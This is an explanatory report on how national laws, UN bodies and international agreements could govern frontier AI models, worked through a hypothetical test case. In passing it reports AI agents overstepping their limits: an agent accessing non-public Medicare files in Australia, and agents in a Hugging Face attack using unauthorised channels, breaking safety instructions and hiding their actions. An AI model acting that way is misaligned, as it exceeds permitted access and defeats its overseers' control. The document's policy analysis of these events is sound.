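California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

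The state can also fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, which makes part of their voluntary promises legally binding. In the test case, if the developer's framework required safeguards at the highest risk level, California could fine the developer for training without them. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The fines are also small. At $1 million per violation, a court would have to find more than 20 violations for the fines to change the company's choice in the earlier example.

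New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets higher fines for repeat violations. Illinois also has a frontier AI law. The Trump administration wants a single national policy instead, which it set out in a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding one would take Congress or a court.

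### China and the United Kingdom

China regulates public AI services more than the training of models. Under the 2023 Interim Measures, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. The assessment largely concerns content, including political content. Officials can ask about the training data and how the algorithm works, and they can have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules.

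Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so the Measures as written would not cover the rival's model in the test case while the rival was still training it. The Chinese government could still influence the rival in other ways, including through informal pressure.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, and no statute lets it delay a release. Anthropic says the institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. This arrangement has produced useful expertise, but it is fragile, as the American order of June showed. The order barred all foreign nationals, and its wording would have covered British testers.

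### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files. The Australian government did not learn of this until September.

The harm was probably small, because the government's review found no access to sensitive personal data. But the delay would have mattered if the agent had copied patients' records or left malicious software behind. Unlike Hugging Face in July, Australia depended on the company to disclose the incident, so it could not investigate, secure the portal or warn other agencies until then.

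The foreign laws that apply to OpenAI would not necessarily have helped Australia, because neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law requires the company to tell the Australian government that one of its agents has been inside an Australian system. Under the AI Act, OpenAI must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU. Under California's law, it must report critical safety incidents to the state. California's definition of these incidents mostly concerns deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so it may not cover a break-in that hurt nobody.

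Australia has jurisdiction over the act because its Criminal Code punishes unauthorised access to restricted data and can apply to people abroad when the result occurs in Australia. But section 478.1 requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which is hard to prove if an agent gained access on its own while its operators believed it was contained. The main US federal hacking statute also requires intentional access, although Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. A civil claim for negligence would not require proof of intent, but Australia would still need evidence from a company in California.

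### How far domestic law reaches

A state can regulate a foreign company in several ways, though none covers every case. It can set conditions for selling in its market, as the EU does in Article 2 of the AI Act, which applies the Act to companies that place models on the EU market wherever they are based. It can also control what leaves its territory, as the United States did in June, or punish acts abroad that have effects within its borders, as Australia's Criminal Code does.

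A company can avoid a market's rules by staying out of that market. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. Withholding a model protects Europeans from some misuse by other people in the EU, but not from a foreign attacker who uses the same model or an AI agent that escapes control elsewhere. It also leaves the AI Office with a much weaker claim to examine the model.

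Published weights are harder to control because a recall order can't reach copies others have already made. American export rules also generally exclude published software. The order against Fable 5 could work only because the model ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. Kimi K2.7, which found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, belongs to a family of Chinese models with published weights, and the order to Anthropic didn't restrict it.

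Most of the laws don't clearly cover models used only inside the company that develops them. The AI Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, suggest that its duties do not apply to a model used purely for internal processes if the model is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights in the EU. China's Interim Measures don't cover services the public can't use. California comes closest, requiring large developers to regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the state can't test such a model or order the company to stop using it, even though the company may rely on it to build its next model.

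### Do one jurisdiction's rules become global?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, popularised the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules can spread through markets without a treaty. A multinational that needs European customers may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. If this happened with frontier AI, the AI Office could set a standard for the whole world, and countries such as Australia would benefit without negotiating anything.

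The theory works best where a company can't divide its product between markets. A developer trains one model and usually tests it once, so when it carries out an evaluation for the AI Office, the developer also learns something about the risk to everyone else. Containment is similar, because a secure test environment in California protects computers in both Brussels and Canberra. Rules on evaluation and containment could therefore spread to other markets. TVN24 reports that the Commission sent guidance on outside evaluation with its information requests. If companies adopt that guidance, they will probably use the same tests for releases elsewhere.

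Release decisions are much easier to divide, because a company can launch in one region and not another, limit some functions to certain customers, or keep a model for its own staff. EU restrictions on a release would then affect only the EU. The reporting duty has not spread either, as the Medicare case illustrates.

The suspension of Fable 5 reached everyone only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that one jurisdiction can set global rules. The government's June letter on Mythos 5 listed approved organisations by name, and the worldwide restriction no longer applied to them. If companies start verifying their customers' nationality, a future American order could cut off foreigners while the United States kept access, and other countries would still have no say in the decision.

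A large market such as the EU can use its laws to raise the standard of testing and security beyond its borders. But those laws are a poor substitute for a common decision on whether a model should exist or who may use it, and people outside the EU have no vote on them.

### The test case under existing law

Suppose that country A is the United States, country B is an EU member and country C is China, and that the developer is in California. Existing law gives only partial answers to the eight questions.

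| Question | Who can answer it now | Conflict or gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the rating correct? | US agencies if the developer agrees, and possibly the AI Office | The AI Office's power before release is disputed, and a US order could block its access |
| 2. May training continue? | Mainly the developer | No authority in the table has a clear power to stop it |
| 3. May the data centre keep supplying computing power? | Possibly B's government, under its general laws | The AI Act's duties fall on the model's provider |
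| 4. Must the rival stop too? | China's government | Nobody can impose the same conditions on both companies |
| 5. Who may use the model? | The developer, within US export rules | An American order could exclude hospitals and banks abroad |
| 6. Who learns of the result? | The developer, subject to EU and state reporting rules | No general duty to tell other affected states |
| 7. What if someone refuses? | Each authority, within its own reach | No penalty for a state that refuses to act |
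| 8. What ends the restriction? | Whoever imposed it | No shared test, so one authority may lift a restriction while another keeps it |

The sharpest conflict is over access to the model. The AI Office might request access under Article 92 while the US Commerce Department bars foreign nationals, including European inspectors, under export law. The developer could then obey one authority only by breaking the other's rules. The department could issue a licence for the inspectors, but no EU official could make it do so. The developer might offer the inspectors written results instead, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to trust them.

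The EU is better able than the other authorities to regulate a company's foreign rival. If both companies sell models in Europe, the AI Office can send them the same questions and threaten them with fines on the same scale. Its August requests already went to American and Chinese companies. This power is the nearest thing in current law to a rule that binds competitors in different countries, but a rival that sells only in China could ignore it.

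The data centre is on European soil, but the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to the company that provides the model and do not provide for an order to cut off computing power. The government of country B might find a basis for such an order in its security or energy laws, or the United States might use export conditions on American chips. Either way, the developer could move the work to another data centre if one were available.

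The rival is about 120 days behind. The AI Office sent its first requests for information 100 days before Mätzler wrote about them on 2 December. A Commerce Department letter could arrive within a day, but it would govern foreigners' access and would not necessarily stop a company's American staff from training models.

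## What the United Nations bodies can decide

The United States, China and every EU country belong to the United Nations, so a UN decision could in principle apply to an AI developer, the data centres it uses and its rivals at once. Several UN bodies have taken up frontier AI since 2025. But under the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, only the Security Council can order governments to act on it.

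| Body | Members | How it works | What it produces | Legal force for states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All 193 member states | Majority vote, two-thirds on important questions, or no vote at all | Resolutions | Mostly recommendations |
| Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Reviews existing research | Annual reports and thematic briefs | None |
| Global Dialogue | Governments, companies, researchers and others | Meets for up to two days a year | A summary by the co-chairs | None |
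| Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | Nine votes in favour and no veto | Resolutions and statements | Its decisions bind every member |
| Secretary-General | One official | Proposes, and can alert the Council | Reports and appeals | None |

### The General Assembly and its expert panel

The General Assembly can decide how the UN spends its money and which committees it has, but it can mostly only make recommendations to governments. It can also start treaty negotiations, but the states that matter most may stay out. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

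On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance without a vote. Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both to non-military AI. The Panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel can therefore explain what a pause in training would probably achieve, but it can't tell a government to order one. It works from existing research and has no right to demand a company's documents, enter a laboratory or test an unreleased model.

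The Secretary-General, the UN's chief official, recommended the panel's 40 members after an open call. They serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States, which had asked for a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

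The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to try to regulate or stifle new technologies. Spain's delegate replied that AI requires governance frameworks "that no State can build by itself". The American complaint is wrong about the Panel, which cannot regulate because it may not prescribe anything. It makes more sense as a worry about future rules, since a government that accepts the Panel's findings will find it harder to reject rules based on them.

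The Panel's independence from industry is also open to doubt. Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. But the resolution excludes only UN employees, so people who work for AI companies can serve. It also encourages the private sector to help fund the Panel and the Dialogue, provided the contributions are public. Disclosure helps readers judge a member's views, but it doesn't remove a conflict of interest. The argument for allowing members from AI companies is that a total ban would exclude some of the people who know frontier models best.

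The UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings, whereas governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. This gives the Panel more independence from governments and lets it publish faster and more bluntly, but no government has accepted its conclusions before publication.

### What the Panel has found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The Panel also noted that governments need scientific evidence to act well, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. An annual review of published research is particularly likely to come too late, which is one reason the Panel also writes thematic briefs.

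The first of these, on the Hugging Face incident, came out on 21 September, 70 days after the peak of the attack ended. The Panel defines loss of control by whether humans can "reliably" control an AI system. OpenAI stopped its agents in July, but they had been using unauthorised message boards since May, so its control over them was hardly reliable. The definition is useful for analysis but too loose to trigger a legal duty, because it does not state how often control must fail, or for how long.

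Researchers had long warned that losing control of an AI system requires three conditions: a misaligned goal (one the developers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, said all three had occurred together in a real system. The Panel considered OpenAI's evident neglect of basic cybersecurity less serious than the possibility that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions, and hide what they do. Better-secured test environments would address the neglect, but they might not contain agents that understand the safeguards and plan around them.

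The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not take the uncertainty about one as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The Panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the Security Council's field of work.

This is a serious assessment to produce in ten weeks, and one produced as quickly in the test case would arrive before the rival caught up. But in September the Panel had a lot of evidence, including long reports by OpenAI, METR and Redwood. In the test case, the evidence is a rating inside one company, so the experts would have little to assess unless the developer published its results or invited the Panel in.

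### The Global Dialogue

The resolution describes the Dialogue as "a platform to discuss international cooperation". It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, days before the attack on Hugging Face reached its peak. One co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, said the process had drawn more than 4,000 participants, over 1,500 written submissions and representatives of 170 countries (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Guterres later said the Dialogue was the first debate on AI for 111 of the countries taking part.

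The formal outcome of each Dialogue is a summary written by its two co-chairs, who don't have to negotiate the text, but it commits nobody. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told governments and companies not to wait until all 193 members agreed on a framework before protecting children from AI. Guterres said that the Dialogue deals only with civilian AI, even though the same models and chips are now used on the battlefield. This limit could matter in the test case too. A model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to an army, so a government could take it out of the Dialogue's remit by treating it as a military project.

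The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate. Its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These understandings would be soft law at most.

### How the Security Council can bind states

The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Most of its power comes from four articles of the Charter.

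Article 39 lets the Council determine that something is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat, and the Council has read the word broadly. In 2014, it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, so a threat need not involve an attack. A dangerous AI model could therefore qualify if enough members agreed.

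Once it has made such a finding, the Council can use Article 41 to order measures short of armed force. The article mentions cutting economic relations and communications, but only as examples. It does not mention courts, yet the Council created a criminal court for the former Yugoslavia in 1993, and the court's own appeals chamber later upheld Article 41 as the legal basis. By the same reasoning, the Council could probably set up an AI inspectorate or require states to suspend certain training runs.

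Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. This is the clearest existing case of delegated authority. The Council normally creates a duty when it "decides" that states "shall" do something, but usually not when it "urges" or "calls upon" them to do it.

Under Article 27, a Security Council decision on substance needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. Procedural decisions, such as putting a subject on the agenda, also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed. A member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it orders measures under Article 41. The United States could therefore vote on an order that affected an American company.

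Even a willing government can find it difficult to make a company follow a Council order. The United Nations Participation Act of 1945, the American law that lets the president carry out Article 41 measures, mainly covers dealings with foreign countries and their nationals. It would not clearly let the president stop an American company from training a model in California.

### Resolutions 1373 and 1540

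Most Security Council orders concern a particular country or conflict. A rule for frontier AI would have to apply to every state for as long as the danger lasted. The Council has imposed such general duties before, most importantly concerning terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

The Security Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The resolution required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven and report to a new committee within 90 days. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified, and the Council made them binding on all states. The committee still exists. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that the Council marked the 25th anniversary of the attacks with a meeting on terrorists' use of AI and drones, and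 that talks over a non-binding statement had reportedly been tense, partly because of new wording on technology.

Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, meaning people or groups acting without a government's lawful authority. States must outlaw attempts by these actors to make or acquire such weapons, and any help with those attempts. They must also secure dangerous materials and control exports. A committee tracks their progress, largely from the states' own reports, but can't punish anyone.

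Resolution 1540 already covers part of the AI problem, since every state should already have made it a crime for someone to build a biological weapon, with or without an AI model. The resolution does not require developers to test whether their models could help someone do this, or to withhold models that could. A new resolution could add those duties without creating a new kind of law.

Critics object that this is law-making without consent. States normally accept general rules by joining a treaty, which their parliaments can examine and reject. With these two resolutions, 15 governments wrote rules for all the others. In the debate on resolution 1540, India warned that legislation by the Council could upset the balance between the Council and the Assembly. Pakistan, a member of the Council at the time, had similar doubts but voted in favour.

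Defenders reply that states consented when they joined the UN and accepted Article 25. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace", which need not be a single event in one place. Both resolutions also passed unanimously. This reply is good legally but weaker politically, because the permanent members are the only states that can never be bound against their will.

The precedents are less encouraging for frontier AI than they look, because the permanent members gave up little by agreeing to act against terrorists and weapons smugglers, whom no one on the Council defended. A resolution on frontier AI would restrict some of the most valuable companies in two of those members, the United States and China.

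### The meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council first met formally on AI only in July 2023, under a British presidency, and the United States convened another meeting in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency, argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. If the Council accepted that argument, AI would fall within its remit on much the same grounds as the weapons in resolution 1540.

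The four guests who spoke included Bengio and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. According to Xinhua, Altman wanted quick and accurate incident reports, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other of new vulnerabilities. He also said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

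Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for common testing standards and for evaluation systems that keep pace with the technology, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he called for verification and international reporting of serious incidents as well.

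Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was the least alarmed, although his company had been the victim of the attack. He wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosure, but he thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI and criticised "fear-based narratives". His company had used a less restricted Chinese model against the attack, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A Council order restricting access to capable models could take such tools away from defenders as well as attackers.

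The permanent members disagreed about what the UN should do. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI development or "to constrain it with new global governance structures". He wanted the Council and similar bodies to help governments share good practice. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, but accused certain major powers of a "quest for digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Russia's deputy ambassador argued that each state should decide for itself how to keep humans in control of AI, and that any talks must be between governments and proceed by consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). France wanted common rules within the UN. Ed Miliband, the British foreign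 secretary, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies.

The meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, according to RMF24's Polish report *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. This was unsurprising, because France had called the meeting as a briefing. The American and Russian statements are more informative, because either country could veto a resolution and both had just explained why they might.

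### The test case before the Council

Suppose again that the developer is in the United States, the data centre is in an EU country and the rival is in China. A Council meeting would be fairly easy to get, because any UN member can bring a threatening situation to the Council's attention and nine Council members can put it on the agenda over American objections.

The Council would then need evidence. It could ask Bengio to brief it again, but he would know only what the developer had disclosed. It could also set up its own investigation, as it did in 2015 to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. That would require a substantive vote, which the United States could veto, as Russia vetoed the renewal of the Syria investigation in 2017.

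If it had the votes, the Security Council could settle most of the case with one resolution. It could find that further training without agreed containment was a threat to the peace. It could then require the United States to halt the training run until inspectors approved the containment, require the EU country to suspend the data centre's work, and impose the same conditions on China's company when its model reached the same level. It could also order every state to report such models and impose sanctions on any government that refused. No other body has the legal power to do all of this.

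The Security Council would almost certainly not adopt such an order. The United States, which rejected global control of AI in September, would have to accept an order against its own developer. China might welcome a pause in the United States, but not the matching condition for its own company. After a veto, a 2022 rule would require the General Assembly to meet within ten working days to debate it, and the Assembly could recommend that the developer pause. The United States would have to defend its vote in public, but the training could continue.

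If the developer were in South Korea, which has no veto, the Security Council could stop it. China would have a commercial reason to support an order that exempted its own company. The Council therefore has the least power over the countries leading AI development, where that power is most needed for frontier AI safety.

Ending the restriction would also cause trouble. An order with no expiry date stays in force until the Council adopts another resolution, which any permanent member can veto. China, for example, could keep an American model restricted long after its developer had fixed the problem. An expiry date would prevent this, but then any permanent member could make the restriction lapse by vetoing its renewal. The Council could reduce these risks by writing the conditions for release into the original resolution and letting a technical body decide when a developer has met them.

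The Security Council's speed depends more on political will than on procedure. Resolution 1373 took 17 days. Resolution 1540 took about seven months from President George W. Bush's call for it in September 2003, which is longer than the four months by which the rival trails in the test case. If Washington and Beijing had already agreed on terms, the Council could make them binding on everyone else within days. Without such an agreement, the Council's legal power over frontier AI is of little practical use.

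### Bridgetown and the year ahead

With the Council divided, Guterres turned to a non-binding approach. On 23 November, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and left out military AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said of the proposed risk management framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). He said countries could use it to build their own safety systems.

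The summit produced two versions of the request, neither of them binding. The joint call from Bridgetown asked member states to "begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Guterres went further in his own speech, asking them to develop one "within the next year", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

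The framework would combine safety tests, standards and transparency. Independent assessors would examine advanced models, and governments would report serious incidents across borders, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Guterres wanted national approaches that fit together through comparable assessments and common terms, rather than a single approach for every country, as WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports. In the test case, such a framework could help other governments understand the developer's rating and learn of it sooner, but it would not change who decides whether to continue training.

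The summit also discussed a more basic problem, that many countries could not act on a warning if they received one. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the Bridgetown declaration named no donors. Models also have to be tested locally, because they perform much worse in some languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to Vukosi Marivate, a member of the Scientific Panel. Passing a safety test in English may reveal little about how a model behaves in those languages.

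Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted to go further and make an off-switch a condition of purchase, so that her government could stop using a system it had bought. A buyer can demand this without a treaty, though a small country has little bargaining power on its own. The switch would protect Barbados from products it had bought, but not from an agent attacking from abroad.

Support for the framework from the two leading AI powers is doubtful. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from the United States or China, although organisers had expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend. Other governments are more willing, and by 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call for control of frontier models, up from 22 states in September. Developers may matter as much as governments. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio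 Lula da Silva, complained in September that technology companies were bypassing the UN and its Panel, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Guterres will leave office before it is clear whether states have met his deadline. His term ends on 31 December, and the UN had not yet selected his successor in late November, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. He promised to advise his successor to treat AI as a priority. The Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto, so the United States or China could block a candidate whose plans for AI it disliked. The new Secretary-General can bring a dangerous model to the Council's attention under Article 99 of the Charter but cannot give orders to a state or a company.

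The Assembly can discuss the framework at its informal plenary on 15 December, before Guterres leaves. In 2027, the Dialogue's co-chairs will look for common understandings to inform a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which will take place in the Assembly session that opens that September. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue under their present terms. It could widen the Panel's mandate, for example by asking it to assess individual models before release. Even then, the Panel could examine a model only if the developer agreed or a national law required the developer to give it access.

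## Agreements and networks outside the United Nations

The United States and China, the leading AI powers, can each block a binding Security Council decision. Smaller groups of governments can leave out any country that objects, and since 2023 such groups have produced a code of conduct, a network of testing institutes and a human rights treaty. China has founded its own organisation. Most of these arrangements are not legally binding, and few include both the United States and China.

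### The G7 code and the AI summits

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, began the Hiroshima process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October, it published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its recommendations include testing models before and after release, reporting incidents and protecting model weights from theft.

In February 2025, the OECD added a reporting framework. Companies answer a long questionnaire about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. The answers make companies easier to compare, and publishing a false answer carries legal risk in countries with strong consumer protection laws. But the OECD does not audit the answers. In the test case, the developer could truthfully report that it tests for cyber risk without mentioning that its unreleased model had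 just reached the highest level. The rival in China, which is outside the G7, would have little reason to answer.

China took part in the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. There, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". AI companies made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026.

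The summits gained signatories partly because their focus changed. Bletchley was about safety, while New Delhi was mostly about access to AI and its economic benefits. Each host chooses the agenda, and no permanent staff checks whether governments kept the promises they made at the previous summit. None of the declarations is legally binding.

### Joint tests by the safety institutes

The one lasting result of the summits was a network of government AI safety institutes. The United Kingdom and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley meeting, other governments followed, and the institutes formed the network in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation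 and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had already done.

The network's members can test the same model in the same way, which no UN body can do. In a joint exercise in 2025, led by Singapore, all the founding members except the United States examined whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. They tested two models with published weights in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Another AI model and human reviewers both graded the answers.

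The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability, measured against the human reviewers, also varied by language. The institutes concluded that they needed translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for reviewers.

This work was useful and supports the case for local testing made at Bridgetown. But the models were already public, so nobody had to decide whether to release them. The institutes also had no agreed threshold for an unsafe result. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests in English and 80% in Telugu. The network has no rule for deciding whether that model should stay off the market, or which figure to use if two institutes get different results.

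A later exercise tested AI agents, which are closer to the problem in the test case. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The participants focused on how to run the tests rather than on how dangerous the models were, because the methods were still immature. The network would need the unreleased model to check the developer's rating in the test case, and it has no power to demand it.

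### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. It was the first international treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. A framework convention sets aims and institutions and leaves detailed duties for later. The first signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom, Israel and the United States, then under President Biden. Canada and Japan signed in 2025.

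Signing the convention does not by itself bind a state to its duties. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including three members of the Council of Europe. At the end of 2025, more than a year after it opened for signature, it still did not have enough ratifications. A new US administration that opposes international regulation has little reason to ratify a convention its predecessor signed.

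Governments that ratify the convention must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16 also requires them to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but each government makes that judgement for itself. Each can also choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means.

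The exemptions in Article 3 matter more for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though other international law still applies to those activities. A government could therefore keep the developer's model outside the convention by treating it as a military matter, as it could with the UN's Global Dialogue.

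The convention also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Lawyers could argue that the convention still covers a test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, since agents that break into other people's computers can expose private data. That argument is harder to make when nothing has escaped yet, as in the test case.

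The convention's members will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations but can't order a country to stop a training run. An amendment takes effect only after every party accepts it. A binding treaty can thus leave almost every decision about a particular model with national governments.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. China had proposed it a year earlier (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The founders included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders.

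The founding agreement is a treaty that creates an independent organisation of governments based in Shanghai, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists its aims as international cooperation, global governance, and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". These aims are broad enough to cover almost any activity. However, a treaty can establish an organisation without giving it any authority over its subject, and Xinhua's account mentions no power to inspect a laboratory or give orders to a member.

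The organisation could still become important. Many of its members have no large AI companies and little influence in the G7 or the network of institutes, and China can offer them technology, training and a say in decisions. In the test case, however, only the rival's government is a member. If the organisation gained power over developers, it could restrain the rival but not the leading company, and China would be unlikely to agree to that.

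### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 people, many of them by video, that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil society groups also signed, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

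The signatories made commitments in three areas. They promised a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks that builds on the work of the network of institutes. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a public repository, in a standard format so that people can compare them.

They also promised to improve early warning and reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. They will study whether this needs a new international mechanism, and governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

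Under the remaining commitment, on responsibility, developers are to disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their models, and build in ways to shut the models down. Governments agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. Australia has not signed, although such clarity would have helped it after the Medicare incident.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks effective enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The signatories did not agree on any shared limits to risk. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* expresses doubt about how much the commitments can achieve without the United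 States and China.

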